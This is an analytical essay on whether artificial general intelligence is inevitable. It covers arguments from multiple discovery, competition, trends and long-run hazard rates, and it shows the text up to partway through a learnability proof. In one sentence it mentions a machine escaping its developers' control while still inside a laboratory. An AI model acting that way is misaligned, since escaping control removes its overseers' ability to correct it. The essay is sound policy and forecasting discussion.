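# Is artificial general intelligence inevitable? The arguments, and what nuclear power and cryptocurrency show

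## What it means to call AGI inevitable

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or surpasses people across nearly all intellectual tasks. Companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are trying to build it. Some of the people who run these companies, and some of their critics, believe AGI will come no matter what anyone decides. Others think people can choose whether to build it, and they point to earlier technologies whose promoters sounded just as sure.

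In 2019 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the case for inevitability to Cade Metz, a New York Times reporter, saying, "Technology happens because it is possible" (NZ Herald, 2023). Altman compared his company to the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. His remark paraphrased Robert Oppenheimer, who led that project and thought scientific progress made the bomb inevitable.

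The physics behind the bomb also made nuclear power possible, but reactors never came to supply the share of the world's electricity that forecasters once expected. Borretti (2026), in *On Inevitability*, cites nuclear power as a technology that would have paid off but that societies gave up out of excessive caution. He calls it "effectively illegal everywhere", which is too strong, since several countries are building reactors now. Still, the economic prize was not enough to get it built on the scale forecast. The physicist Ron Belmont (2026), in *Is “AI” Inevitable?*, makes a similar argument using cryptocurrency, digital money that people can send without a bank, which technology executives also touted as the next big thing.

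The cryptocurrency reply is partly about the credibility of the people who call AI inevitable. Belmont asks what they stand to gain, and the programmer Stephen Diehl, in *The AI Backlash is to be Expected*, lists cryptocurrency among the broken promises that have taught the public to distrust the technology industry. This is a fair reason to discount a sales pitch, but it is weak evidence about what machines can do. In trainplace's *On the AI Future and the Crypto Future*, a writer who works in the cryptocurrency industry considers crypto a dead end but thinks AI will inevitably take over the economy, and so has to explain to friends how to tell the two lofty promises apart.

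### What would count as AGI

Whether anyone has built AGI depends on the definition. Metz described OpenAI's goal as a machine that could do anything the human brain could do. The political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, use a looser definition, AI that can match or surpass human intelligence across a range of tasks. Readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten have argued over a third definition, AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs.

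Suppose a system writes software and proves theorems better than most professionals, but cannot learn an unfamiliar job over several months the way a new employee does. It arguably meets Fisher and Severini's definition but fails Metz's. Whether it passes the 90% test depends on how many jobs need that kind of learning. There is a similar disagreement about real systems. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in April 2026 that researchers still had to solve continuous learning, memory and reasoning before AGI would exist, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). Someone with a looser definition could have said that the systems available that month were already AGI.

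"Nearly all intellectual tasks" is one of the stricter definitions of AGI. It is based on what a machine can do, and leaves open whether the machine understands anything or has experiences.

### Five claims

A person who calls AGI inevitable may mean any of these:

1. AGI is possible in principle.
2. Someone will build AGI some day.
3. Someone will build AGI by a given date.
4. Someone will build AGI whatever people choose to do about it.
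5. AGI will transform society once it exists.

Only the claim about choice is a claim that AGI is inevitable in the strict sense. People often defend one of the other claims and then talk as if they had established the claim about choice.

AGI can be possible without being inevitable. In his essay Keep the Future Human, the physicist Anthony Aguirre takes the prospect of AGI seriously but calls its inevitability "a choice masquerading as fate". He wants hard international limits on how capable and general AI may become. If such limits held permanently, nobody would ever build AGI, even though it would remain possible.

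Borretti, who is writing mainly about superintelligence (AI far beyond any human ability), complains that "inevitable" covers the whole future, over which almost anything will happen, including human extinction. Nothing that happens this century could refute a claim with no deadline, and it gives no guidance on what to do this year. He proposes attaching a number of years, so that someone who expects AGI within five years would call it "5-inevitable".

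A prediction that AGI will arrive by a certain date can be wrong even if AGI does eventually arrive. Fisher and Severini recount that the American historian Henry Adams proposed a "Law of Acceleration" by extrapolating from how fast coal extraction doubled. In 1909 he predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Technology kept advancing, but progress had not become infinite by then. Hassabis has moved his dates for AGI earlier while continuing to believe that it will come. In December 2025 he put it five to ten years off, by May 2026 he was suggesting around 2030, and later that year he said 2028 or 2029.

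Correctly predicting when a technology will arrive doesn't show that choice was irrelevant either. The United States had an atomic bomb in 1945 because its government decided to pay for one. A well-informed observer in 1943 might have predicted the bomb with great confidence, but partly because he expected the government not to cancel the project. Similarly, a forecaster today could give AGI a 95% chance of arriving by 2035 and still believe that an international treaty would stop it, because she doesn't expect a treaty. Belmont's charitable reading of "inevitable" as "very likely to happen" makes it a much weaker claim.

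Altman's position shows how these can differ. In September 2026 he agreed with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that "we need to pace the frontier", as NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO On Slowing Down AI* (2026) reported. Earlier that year, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei had called humanity's coming transition to powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable". Both men can be consistent if they mean that AGI will arrive eventually but people control the speed. That view is harder to reconcile with the 2019 remark, which taken literally means that possibility alone is sufficient. If people can keep renewing a slowdown, the result looks much like a decision not to build AGI.

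But if "whatever people choose" covers every possible choice, no human product is inevitable, because everyone on earth could refuse to build it. The journalist Garrison Lovely argues along these lines in his newsletter Obsolete, answering Altman that technology comes from deliberate human choices and that people have redirected it before. A defender of inevitability can accept all of that and reply that universal refusal won't happen. So the claim worth arguing about is this narrower one: no choice that governments, companies or the public could *realistically* make would prevent AGI. An essay by the AI startup Mechanize defends a view of this kind. Most of the dispute is over which choices are realistic, and past technologies are evidence about that.

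The outlook behind the strict claim is called technological determinism. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) defines its strong form as the view that technology develops by an internal logic and dictates how society changes. The paper rejects this as an account of much of human history because institutions and interests help steer technology, though it grants that physical and energy limits will constrain any future AI. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) finds the same outlook in a 2024 essay by Altman, where a single sentence goes from melting sand to computer chips to AI systems that create better AI. This account leaves out the firms and investors who decided to do these things. That is a good observation about rhetoric, but a slanted account can still end in a true prediction. Altman's essay is also less deterministic than it looks, since he says further progress requires "human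 will" as well as computing power and energy.

A technology that is hard to prevent may not be transformative. Cryptocurrency was hard to prevent because anyone with a computer could write the software and run it, yet fewer than 3% of Americans have ever made a payment with it, according to Belmont. Someone could believe that AGI is equally hard to prevent but will also change less than its builders expect.

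### Built, adopted, displacing

It helps to divide a technology's progress into three stages. The technology is *built* when it exists and works, *adopted* when people use it widely, and *displacing* when it replaces what came before.

Cryptocurrency works, and many people hold it as a speculative investment, but it has not replaced banks as its enthusiasts predicted. Nuclear reactors also work and supply electricity in many countries, but they have not replaced coal and gas. Because both technologies were built, they are harder to use as evidence against the claim that someone will build AGI than against forecasts of how far and how fast it will spread.

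The delay between stages can change a forecast considerably. The Astral Codex Ten discussion started from a 1 in 4 chance of AGI by 2027. A commenter combined this with the separate claim about the "diffusion gap", the delay before employers replace people with AGI, and put the chance that AI would replace half of knowledge-work positions by 2030 at 1 in 16. This implies a 1 in 4 chance of diffusion that fast if AGI arrives by 2027. Someone could therefore be fairly worried about AGI arriving soon and still think mass replacement of office workers by 2030 very unlikely.

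Different fears also concern different stages. Mass unemployment requires displacement, but a machine that escapes its developers' control might do great harm while still inside one laboratory.

### Transformationalists and skeptics

Fisher and Severini think that people who disagree about the future of AI disagree mostly about history and how technology changes, and much less about the machines. They sort these people into two camps. *Transformationalists* expect continued AI development to change society profoundly. *Skeptics* doubt that AI can or will do so. Fisher and Severini set aside the separate question of whether the change would be good or bad.

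Each camp has a strong and a weak form. Strong transformationalists are certain. In 1983 Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, declared that a technological "singularity" was bound to come, meaning a point at which runaway progress carries humanity beyond anything familiar. He added that the technical route to it was unpredictable and unimportant. The inventor Ray Kurzweil tried to supply the argument that Vinge's claim lacked. He says each technology follows an S-curve, in which growth starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. But each technology also builds on earlier ones and grows faster than they did, so overall progress stays exponential. On this basis he expects human and machine intelligence to merge in the mid-2040s. Fisher and Severini count Altman and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, among the strong transformationalists.

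The philosopher Nick Bostrom's view is an example of the weak form. He wrote in 2009 that a radical transformation of humanity depends on whether current trends in technology continue and whether superintelligence is feasible. He thought both conditions were likely but not guaranteed.

Weak skeptics also make long-range forecasts, but they predict different curves. Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, argues that anything subject to competition eventually reaches a limit, and that what Kurzweil takes for an exponential is the steep middle of an S-curve. Strong skeptics distrust long-range forecasting itself. Margaret Boden, a philosopher of AI, thought predictions so far ahead were not worth making. The economist Daron Acemoglu limited his estimate of AI's effects to the next ten years.

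The two strong positions differ in certainty, although their labels suggest symmetry. A strong transformationalist is sure that AGI is coming, but Boden, a strong skeptic, did not rule it out. Fisher and Severini also class the philosopher John Searle as a strong skeptic because he held that intelligence may be inherently biological, which is a different claim from Boden's. Searle's best-known argument is that a program could give all the right answers without understanding them. If so, AGI defined by performance could arrive without refuting him. The classification also has no obvious place for someone who expects AGI by 2030 and thinks society will absorb it slowly.

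Fisher and Severini identify three questions that divide the camps, none of them purely technical. The first is whether intelligence can exist outside biology, and whether we would recognize it. The second is how much of the past a forecaster should reason from, and how far ahead; Kurzweil, for example, begins with the Big Bang. The third is whether progress speeds up, holds steady or slows down. Fisher and Severini approach this last question by comparing innovations, *I*, with the bottlenecks that hold up further progress, *B*. If *B* > *I*, technology stagnates. If *B* = *I*, it advances at a steady rate. If *B* < *I*, each innovation makes the next one easier, leading to the runaway growth that Vinge and Kurzweil foresaw.

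Their claim that no answer to these questions can be scientifically proved seems overstated. Every intellectual task that a machine masters is some evidence about what non-biological systems can do, and growth curves can be checked against later data. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at around 72%; adoption in the United States is now around 92%.

Their argument about the burden of proof is stronger. A transformationalist has to believe that non-biological intelligence is feasible, that the long-run pattern of history will persist and that technology will keep growing exponentially. A strong transformationalist has to be certain of all three. Someone who is 90% sure of each, and treats them as independent, should be only about 73% sure of all three together. But this burden applies to predicting that society will be transformed soon. The claim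 that someone will build AGI some day doesn't require exponential growth, since steady progress would get there later.

Belief in inevitability can also help bring about AGI. Vinge argued in 1993 that the advantage of being first would drive people to build superintelligent machines. Fisher and Severini conclude that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe it was. Borretti describes an executive who reasons that the technology is coming soon anyway, so his company should build it first. When such an executive predicts AGI, he is partly announcing what he intends to do, so his prediction is poor evidence that AGI would arrive if he and his rivals decided not to build it.

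## Arguments that AGI will be built whatever people choose

If the executives now racing to build AGI all changed their minds, AGI would still be inevitable in the strict sense only if somebody else took over and nobody could realistically stop them. People have argued that this would happen, citing the history of invention, competition between companies and countries, and long-run trends in technology. Others argue mathematically that anything with a steady chance of happening must eventually happen.

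### The argument from prerequisites

The three founders of Mechanize, a startup that wants to automate all jobs, think the future of technology is largely fixed. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley. People can put barriers in its way by banning some technologies and pursuing others, but they will only delay its arrival at the valley floor. The argument goes roughly like this:

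1. Every technology depends on earlier ones, so nobody can invent it before its prerequisites exist.
2. Once the prerequisites exist, somebody soon invents it.
3. Societies cannot forgo a technology that offers quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages and has no good substitute.
4. AI that can replace human workers is such a technology, and its prerequisites exist or soon will.
5. So somebody will build it, whatever anyone else decides.

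The conclusion is about machines that do virtually every human job, which goes beyond AGI. Cleaning a room, one of the examples given, takes a robot as well as intelligence. But full automation would require AGI, so the argument, if sound, also applies to AGI.

The first premise is hard to dispute, since nobody could have made a telescope before learning to grind lenses. But a limit on how early a technology can appear doesn't show that it must appear at all, so the argument depends heavily on the second premise.

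The main evidence for the second premise is multiple discovery. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found that they could make aluminum by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. Hans von Ohain reportedly ran a jet engine in Germany in March 1937, and Frank Whittle ran one in Britain the next month. On February 14, 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a caveat (a notice of an invention still in progress) for almost the same design.

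The telephone is the most striking of these cases and also the messiest. Hounshell (1981), in *Two Paths to the Telephone*, treats it as an instructive example of simultaneous invention. He notes that Gray sketched his device three days before filing, while Bell sketched his 24 days after applying for the patent. People have argued ever since about whether the two men worked independently, and some have alleged theft.

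The sociologist Robert Merton drew a general hypothesis from cases like these. He argued in a 1961 paper, quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, that discoveries made only once are the "residual cases, requiring special explanation". Some of his better evidence comes from Henry Cavendish, who died with many of his discoveries still unknown. Other scientists made them again. The legal scholar Lemley reaches a similar view of technology in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*. He cites surveys of hundreds of significant inventions, which found that two or more teams made almost all of them at nearly the same time. He says the exceptions often came from an accident or experimental error.

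Merton's hypothesis is hard to refute, because he counted even a discovery made only once as a potential multiple. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes Merton himself calling the hypothesis "apparently incorrigible".

There is also a problem with the lists. Their compilers went looking for multiples, and they found them. As Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, points out, this shows that several people can have the same idea but doesn't show how often they do. Clancy, who writes about research on innovation, gathered studies that start from a whole field and count the duplicates:

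- In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said somebody had already beaten them to the result they were working on. Clancy infers a risk of about 2.5% over a whole project.
- Among protein structures that biologists worked out between 1999 and 2017, 2.9% had more than one independent discoverer.
- Formal disputes at the US patent office over who invented something first amounted to about 0.02% of successful applications.

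Clancy then asks what would happen to an idea if the person working on it gave up. If somebody else has a 2–3% chance of publishing it each year, the chance that nobody will have done so after twenty years is between 54% and 67%, so most ordinary discoveries would probably still be unmade. Important discoveries are more likely to be made by someone else because more people look for them. The most popular group of related proteins in the data drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. If an important idea has a 10% chance of rediscovery each year, the chance that it stays undiscovered for twenty years is 12%.

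Clancy thinks the fragile discoveries are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards. This supports Barnett and colleagues' argument quite a lot, since everyone in the field can see that AGI would be important. It supports their argument less when applied to the individual ideas that AGI may need, because missing an idea whose importance isn't clear in advance could delay AGI for a long time.

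In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) tried to test Merton's claim with a database of over 40 million journal articles. They looked for papers that displaced the earlier work they cited, meaning that later scientists cited the new paper and stopped citing the old one. When several papers displaced the same predecessor, they counted them as a multiple discovery. Among 12,564 influential papers of this kind, they found that a few predecessors had far more successors than expected under Merton's mathematical model, which assumes that discoveries arrive independently and at random. They concluded that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions, and that funding and infrastructure affect how and when they happen.

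That conclusion goes beyond the data. Two papers can displace the same predecessor without reporting the same discovery. One example pairs Watson and Crick's double helix paper with Franklin and Gosling's, but Watson and Crick had used Franklin's X-ray data. The database also covers only published papers, so it leaves out breakthroughs that nobody made.

Even if every past invention were a case of multiple discovery, that wouldn't show that a technology will be built when people try to stop it. If Bell had given up on the telephone, Gray would probably have patented it, so no single inventor was necessary. But nobody was trying to stop the telephone, so the example doesn't tell us what would have happened if every government had forbidden both men to work on it.

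Barnett and colleagues also apply the second premise to AI. They infer from the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. But the chips existed because people were paying for them, so the short gap partly reflects decisions to invest. *Technocalvinism*, by the startup founder Drago, lists other decisions that affected the timing. Google published the design behind modern language models when keeping it secret would have been more profitable, and OpenAI began with a billion-dollar donation from people who expected no return. Drago thinks choices like these brought AGI decades closer. Nobody can rerun history to test that claim or the opposing claim that the choices made no difference.

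Prerequisites alone are rarely enough to produce an invention. Crawford (2022), who writes about the history of progress, notes that an invention also has to be practical and economically viable, and that even then nobody produces it instantly. Saying that a technology arrives "soon" after its prerequisites is therefore vague, because it can arrive decades later and still seem prompt in hindsight.

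### Separate civilizations and chance

Barnett and colleagues also argue that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem, because societies that had no contact reached the same solutions. When Hernán Cortés arrived in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for over 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, street grids, the concept of zero, currency, tax-collecting bureaucracies and professional armies.

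They include the wheel among the inventions that distant civilizations share. Drago answers that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport. The usual explanation is that the Aztecs had no suitable draft animals, but people could have pushed carts, and the Incas had llamas. He adds that the ancient Greeks built a mechanical computer for tracking the heavens in the second century BC, and nobody built anything similarly complex until at least the fourteenth century AD.

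Mexico has plenty of wheels today, but it got them from Europe. Drago argues that a technology can spread everywhere even if not every society was bound to invent it. This is a good objection to the claim about convergence, but it weakens the conclusion about AGI less, because in a connected world one inventor is enough for a technology to spread.

The shared technologies are also fairly basic. Two societies that both have irrigation and taxes may still differ in everything they develop later, and Spain had ocean-going ships when the Aztecs did not. A more modern comparison is the Cold War, when Soviet and American mathematicians worked in partial isolation for decades. Clancy recounts that the mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. After the Iron Curtain fell, he learned that Soviet scientists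 had done a lot of work on such problems. Still, it is far from clear that Soviet ideas transformed American mathematics, perhaps because both sides already had the most important ones.

Other critics emphasize chance and the influence of a few people. On September 26, 1983, the Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. If he had reported an attack, a nuclear war might have followed, and there might be no AI industry today. On this view, small accidents add up, so histories that start out alike become more different over time.

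This objection is somewhat weaker against Barnett and colleagues, who claim only that humanity will develop "roughly" the same technologies in "roughly" the same order. A war that set technology back two hundred years would ruin a forecast of AGI this century, but people might recover and build it later. Only an accident that did permanent damage could defeat the claim that somebody will build AGI some day.

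### Technologies too useful to give up

The third premise is about restraint. Barnett and colleagues accept that people have limited nuclear power, which has substitutes, and human cloning, whose benefits would take decades to appear. They think restraint fails when a technology's advantages are large and come quickly. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption, but the effort collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet.

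These cases show how hard it is to contain a technology that already exists. The machines were running in British factories, and anyone could copy the encryption software. The other example, the Catholic monarchies that censored printing and failed to stop Protestantism, is about a technology's effects. None of the three was an attempt to prevent an invention, which is what stopping AGI would require.

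Drago complains that the premise is unfalsifiable because its defenders can call a technology's advantages decisive if people develop it and too small if they don't. This is a fair complaint about judgments made in hindsight. Barnett and colleagues could answer it by saying in advance how large an advantage must be and how quickly it must arrive. Then a technology that met the standard but remained unbuilt for, say, fifty years would count against the premise.

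They end their essay by inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable". Drago sees a motive for calling it inevitable, since AI companies are short of talent and benefit if recruits believe that refusing is pointless. Trying to hasten something inevitable isn't contradictory, but inevitability doesn't make it desirable. Keller, who also leans toward technological determinism, objects in *Water Above the Ocean* that the essay offers almost no argument that a highly automated world would be good.

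### The argument from competition

In January 1983 Vernor Vinge wrote in the magazine *Omni*, "We will soon create intelligences greater than our own", a line that the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry preserves. Ten years later he explained why nobody would prevent it. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, argued that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in "deadly fear" of it. His reasoning was roughly this:

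1. Every advance in automation gives an economic, military or even artistic advantage to whoever has it.
2. So anyone who holds back will fall behind a rival who doesn't.
3. Nobody can make sure that every rival holds back.
4. So, if superhuman intelligence is possible, somebody will build it.

Vinge was certain about how people would behave if the technology was feasible. He expected superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030, but he also described how it might never come. Brains might have vastly more computing power than people thought, in which case hardware would improve for a while and then level off without anything "waking up". *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists his later talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?*, under 2007.

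Fisher and Severini call this mechanism the "competition explosion". Today AI companies compete with one another, as do the United States and China. Barnett and colleagues add that any nation that declines to adopt AI will quickly fall far behind. That is plausible once the technology exists, but there is more pressure to adopt a working machine than to pay for one that may not work. A country could also let another take the risk and then copy the result.

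Suppose two rival countries also fear the technology, and each must decide whether to race for AGI or hold back. The made-up numbers below show how good each outcome is for one of the countries.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −12 |
| Race | −2 | −6 |

If the country thought AGI was safe, winning the race unopposed might be worth +5 instead of −2. Racing would then be the better choice whatever the rival did. Vinge's argument works well in this case, a prisoner's dilemma in which both sides race even though both would prefer that neither did.

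With −2 in that cell, the country fears AGI enough that it would rather nobody built it. It now wants to hold back if its rival holds back, and to race if its rival races. Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth −12(1 − *p*) on average, and racing is worth −2*p* − 6(1 − *p*). Holding back is better when *p* is above 75%. So both sides can end up racing out of distrust, but they can also both hold back. Inspections or a treaty could determine which happens.

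The result depends on what governments fear. If a country mainly fears domination by its rival, falling behind is terrible and it will need a lot of reassurance. If it believes that AGI would kill everyone no matter who built it, it has nothing to gain by racing. Vinge's argument is therefore weakest when governments are in "deadly fear" of the machine itself.

Vinge could reply that nobody makes one overall decision about whether to build AGI. People decide on one advance in automation at a time. Each is useful and seems safe, and nobody knows which will be the last safe one. I think this is better than the simple race argument, because a government could fear AGI and still approve every advance that leads to it.

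The number of rivals also matters. If twenty developers each have a 95% chance of holding back, and they decide independently, the chance that all of them do is only about 36%. But companies don't decide independently when a government regulates them. If two governments could each bind all their own companies, and each independently had a 95% chance of doing so, the chance that every company would hold back would be about 90%. Much of the disagreement about competition is over how many independent decision-makers there are.

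### The argument from trends

Ray Kurzweil's case for inevitability relies less on rivalry and more on the shape of history:

1. Because each new S-curve is steeper than the last, technology as a whole, including computing, will keep improving exponentially.
2. With enough computing power, people can build machines as intelligent as themselves.
3. So such machines will arrive, at a date that one can estimate from the curve.

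Kurzweil started with the steady improvement of microchips and extended the pattern to the whole universe, plotting the first chemical structures, living things, brains and human technology on one curve. He calls this pattern the Law of Accelerating Returns. Fisher and Severini report that he describes the Singularity as humanity's "destiny".

Even if the exponential continues, which Modis doubts, the curve doesn't show that people's choices are irrelevant. Chips improved because companies kept spending money on them, so the trend already reflects those decisions. Kurzweil can answer that computing kept improving through wars and depressions, but those wars weren't attempts to stop computing, and governments at war paid for a good deal of the progress.

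Keeping a trend going can also take more and more effort. Fisher and Severini cite a 2020 estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years. At that rate, researchers would need roughly eight times as much effort after 40 years to keep up the same pace of progress. AI that does research could reverse this decline, but someone has to build it first.

The second premise is a separate claim about what computing power can do. In Vinge's scenario, Kurzweil's curve holds for a long time and hardware becomes very powerful, but AGI still doesn't arrive.

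Fisher and Severini find that Mustafa Suleyman sometimes treats exponential growth as a property of technology itself and sometimes attributes it to demand, falling costs and the incentives of inventors and executives. The second explanation is more believable, but it makes the outcome less certain, because laws and taxes can change incentives.

Nick Bostrom's weaker claim depends on technological development continuing and on superintelligence being feasible. It is easier to defend than Kurzweil's law because it requires neither exponential growth nor a date. It also leaves open whether people will choose to stop developing AI, since his first condition would fail if they did. That condition is somewhat ambiguous, though, because medicine and energy technology could keep advancing while a ban blocked AI.

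In 2014, Bostrom used surveys of experts to conclude that human-level machine intelligence would probably arrive by mid-century. Fisher and Severini note that about 68% of the respondents came from conferences run by the people conducting the surveys, and that only 31% of those asked in the more recent survey replied. Like any forecast, the experts' answers also depended on what they expected governments to do, so they can't show that AGI will be built whatever people choose.

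### The long-run argument

One argument for inevitability relies on the length of the future rather than on laws of history. Each year there is some chance that somebody will build AGI. Even if that chance is small, over enough years it should become practically certain that somebody will.

The *hazard rate*, written *h*(*t*), makes this precise. It is the chance per year that somebody builds AGI at time *t*, given that nobody has built it before. Let *S*(*t*) be the chance that AGI still doesn't exist at time *t*. Over a very short period d*t*, this chance falls by *h*(*t*)*S*(*t*)d*t*. Starting from *S*(0) = 1, this gives

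*S*(*T*) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ *h*(*t*) d*t*),

so the chance that somebody builds AGI by time *T* is

*P*(*T*) = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵀ *h*(*t*) d*t*).

The integral is the total hazard accumulated by time *T*. If that total grows without limit, the chance of AGI approaches 100%. Otherwise, the chance levels off below 100%.

Suppose the hazard is 2% a year forever. After a century the total hazard is 0.02 × 100 = 2, and the chance of AGI is 1 − exp(−2), or 86%. The total keeps growing, so the chance approaches 100%. People who say that AGI is only a matter of time usually have this case in mind.

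Now suppose the hazard starts at 2% a year and falls by about 63% every fifty years, so that *h*(*t*) = 0.02 exp(−*t*/50). This could happen if researchers tried the promising approaches first and investors gradually lost interest. The total hazard over all future time is 0.02 × 50 = 1, so the chance that anyone ever builds AGI is 1 − exp(−1), or 63%. Even with unlimited time, there is a 37% chance that nobody builds it.

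If the hazard started at 2% but fell more slowly, as 1/(50 + *t*), its total would grow without limit, and the probability that AGI had arrived would approach 100%. The long-run argument therefore holds only if the hazard doesn't fade too quickly.

The argument also assumes that nothing will permanently stop AI development. Suppose AGI has a constant hazard of 2% a year, and there is a separate hazard of 0.5% a year that something ends AI development forever, such as human extinction or a ban that never lapses. The chance that AGI comes first is then 0.02/(0.02 + 0.005), or 80%.

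The table compares these cases with a rate of 0.2% a year, which might represent strict but imperfect regulation. All the rates are illustrations, not estimates.

| Hazard of AGI | Within 50 years | Within 100 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 2% | 63% | 86% | 100% |
| 2%, fading with a 50-year time constant | 47% | 58% | 63% |
| Constant 2%, with a 0.5% hazard of a permanent stop | 57% | 73% | 80% |
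| Constant 0.2% | 10% | 18% | 100% |

The last row shows that AGI could be inevitable and still be generations away. Regulation that cut the hazard to a tenth would leave AGI certain in the long run, but most people alive today, and probably their children, would never see it. A temporary ban also delays AGI, as Barnett and colleagues say, but a delay of several generations is a large part of what many opponents of AGI want.

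Doubt about whether AGI is feasible also limits the probability one can give to its arrival. Someone who gives a 10% chance that AGI is impossible can't consistently put the chance of its ever arriving above 90%. She should also lower her estimate of the hazard as the years pass without AGI, because each such year is some evidence that AGI is impossible. If she starts out believing that the hazard is 2% a year provided AGI is feasible, her overall estimate should fall to about 1.1% a year after a century without it.

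A defender of inevitability can reply that the hazard is more likely to rise than to fall. As computing gets cheaper, more groups can afford to try to build AGI, and preventing all of them gets harder. A permanent ban is also hard to imagine, since every later generation would have to keep it. These are reasonable grounds for expecting a high probability. But the hazard depends on how many people are trying to build AGI, how much they spend and what their governments allow, whereas the decay rate of a radioactive atom stays the same whatever anyone does.

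## Arguments that AGI may never be built

AGI might never arrive because it is beyond human engineering, or because people could build it but will decide not to. These two reasons don't support each other. If no machine could ever do what people do, a treaty against AGI would be pointless, and supporters of a treaty mostly want one because they think AGI is close. One of them is Anthony Aguirre, whose *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2024) listed fourteen human capacities in which AI still fell well short. For every capacity except sentience, he estimated at most a 30% chance that matching people would require new or poorly known techniques.

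### Programs and understanding

In 1980 John Searle imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook, in English, for handling Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. Searle, who knows no Chinese, looks up the characters by their shapes, follows the rules and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's, without understanding the questions or the answers. A computer running a program also just manipulates symbols by rules, so Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

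Many critics replied that the whole system of man, rulebook and paper understands Chinese, even if the man doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorize the rulebook, leave the room and still not understand Chinese. Philosophers continue to disagree about this.

Searle's Chinese room argument is about which machines have minds. Companies trying to build AGI don't need to settle that question, since Searle grants that the room answers as well as a native speaker. He also believed that brains are machines of a kind, and that an artifact with the same causal powers as a brain could think.

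Some philosophers reject even that use of it. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarizes an argument that people should judge whether machines understand the same way they judge one another, by inferring it from conversation and problem-solving rather than by looking inside their heads.

A lack of understanding would matter more if it caused wrong answers. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points to systems that outperform people on advanced mathematics but sometimes fail at elementary-school problems, or that struggle with reworded questions. This is a good reason to doubt that those systems are AGI. But developers can measure and try to fix such failures, whereas Searle's room makes no mistakes.

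Other arguments that AGI is impossible are about what computers can calculate or learn. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorted the best-known ones by what they imply about computation. The physicist Roger Penrose, for example, thinks that human thought involves something no ordinary computer can compute. He relies on Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of mathematical rules that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Penrose believes that mathematicians can see the truth of such statements anyway. Critics usually reply that mathematicians make mistakes, and that nobody has shown they can reliably recognize truths that a computer could not.

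Guerzhoy found that surprisingly many of the arguments make only the more modest claim that a computer could do the task, but today's language models can't learn it from a feasible amount of data. One example is the AI researcher Yann LeCun's view that a machine needs an internal model of the world. This view leaves other designs open, and LeCun proposed one in the paper where he put it forward. An argument against one kind of machine can be a reason to expect AGI later, but it can't show that AGI is impossible.

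### A proof about learning from human behavior

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) try to prove mathematically that nobody can feasibly build a humanlike mind by training a machine on data. They imagine an engineer who collects examples of what people do. Each example pairs a situation *s* with a behavior *b*, both written as strings of 0s and 1s, and *n* is the length of *s*. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution *D*, which captures how people behave.

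In each situation, some set of behaviors *B*ₛ would pass as human, out of the set *B* of all possible behaviors. The engineer has to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, for which

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*).

The fraction |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| is the chance that a randomly chosen behavior would look human. If 10 out of 1,000 possible behaviors would pass, guessing works 1% of the time, and the program only has to do slightly better. The margin ε(*n*) can shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1/*n*ᵈ for some fixed *d*. The engineer doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as her chance of success stays above a limit of the same form.

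The other generous assumptions are that human thought is a form of computation, so a suitable program exists; that the data contain no errors or bias; and that the engineer can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

Van Rooij and colleagues claim that the task is *intractable* even so, meaning that the number of steps it takes grows faster than any fixed power of *n*. For example, a task that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about a million steps when *n* is 20. When *n* is 100, a computer doing a billion billion steps a second would need about 40,000 years.

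The proof borrows a puzzle from computer science and goes roughly like this:

1. A computer receives strings labeled 0 or 1, along with a promise. Either some short, efficient program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The computer must work out which.
2. This puzzle is intractable, as Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022.
3. Suppose somebody had an efficient method for the engineer's task. They could give it the puzzle's strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviors", then test the programs it produced on fresh examples.
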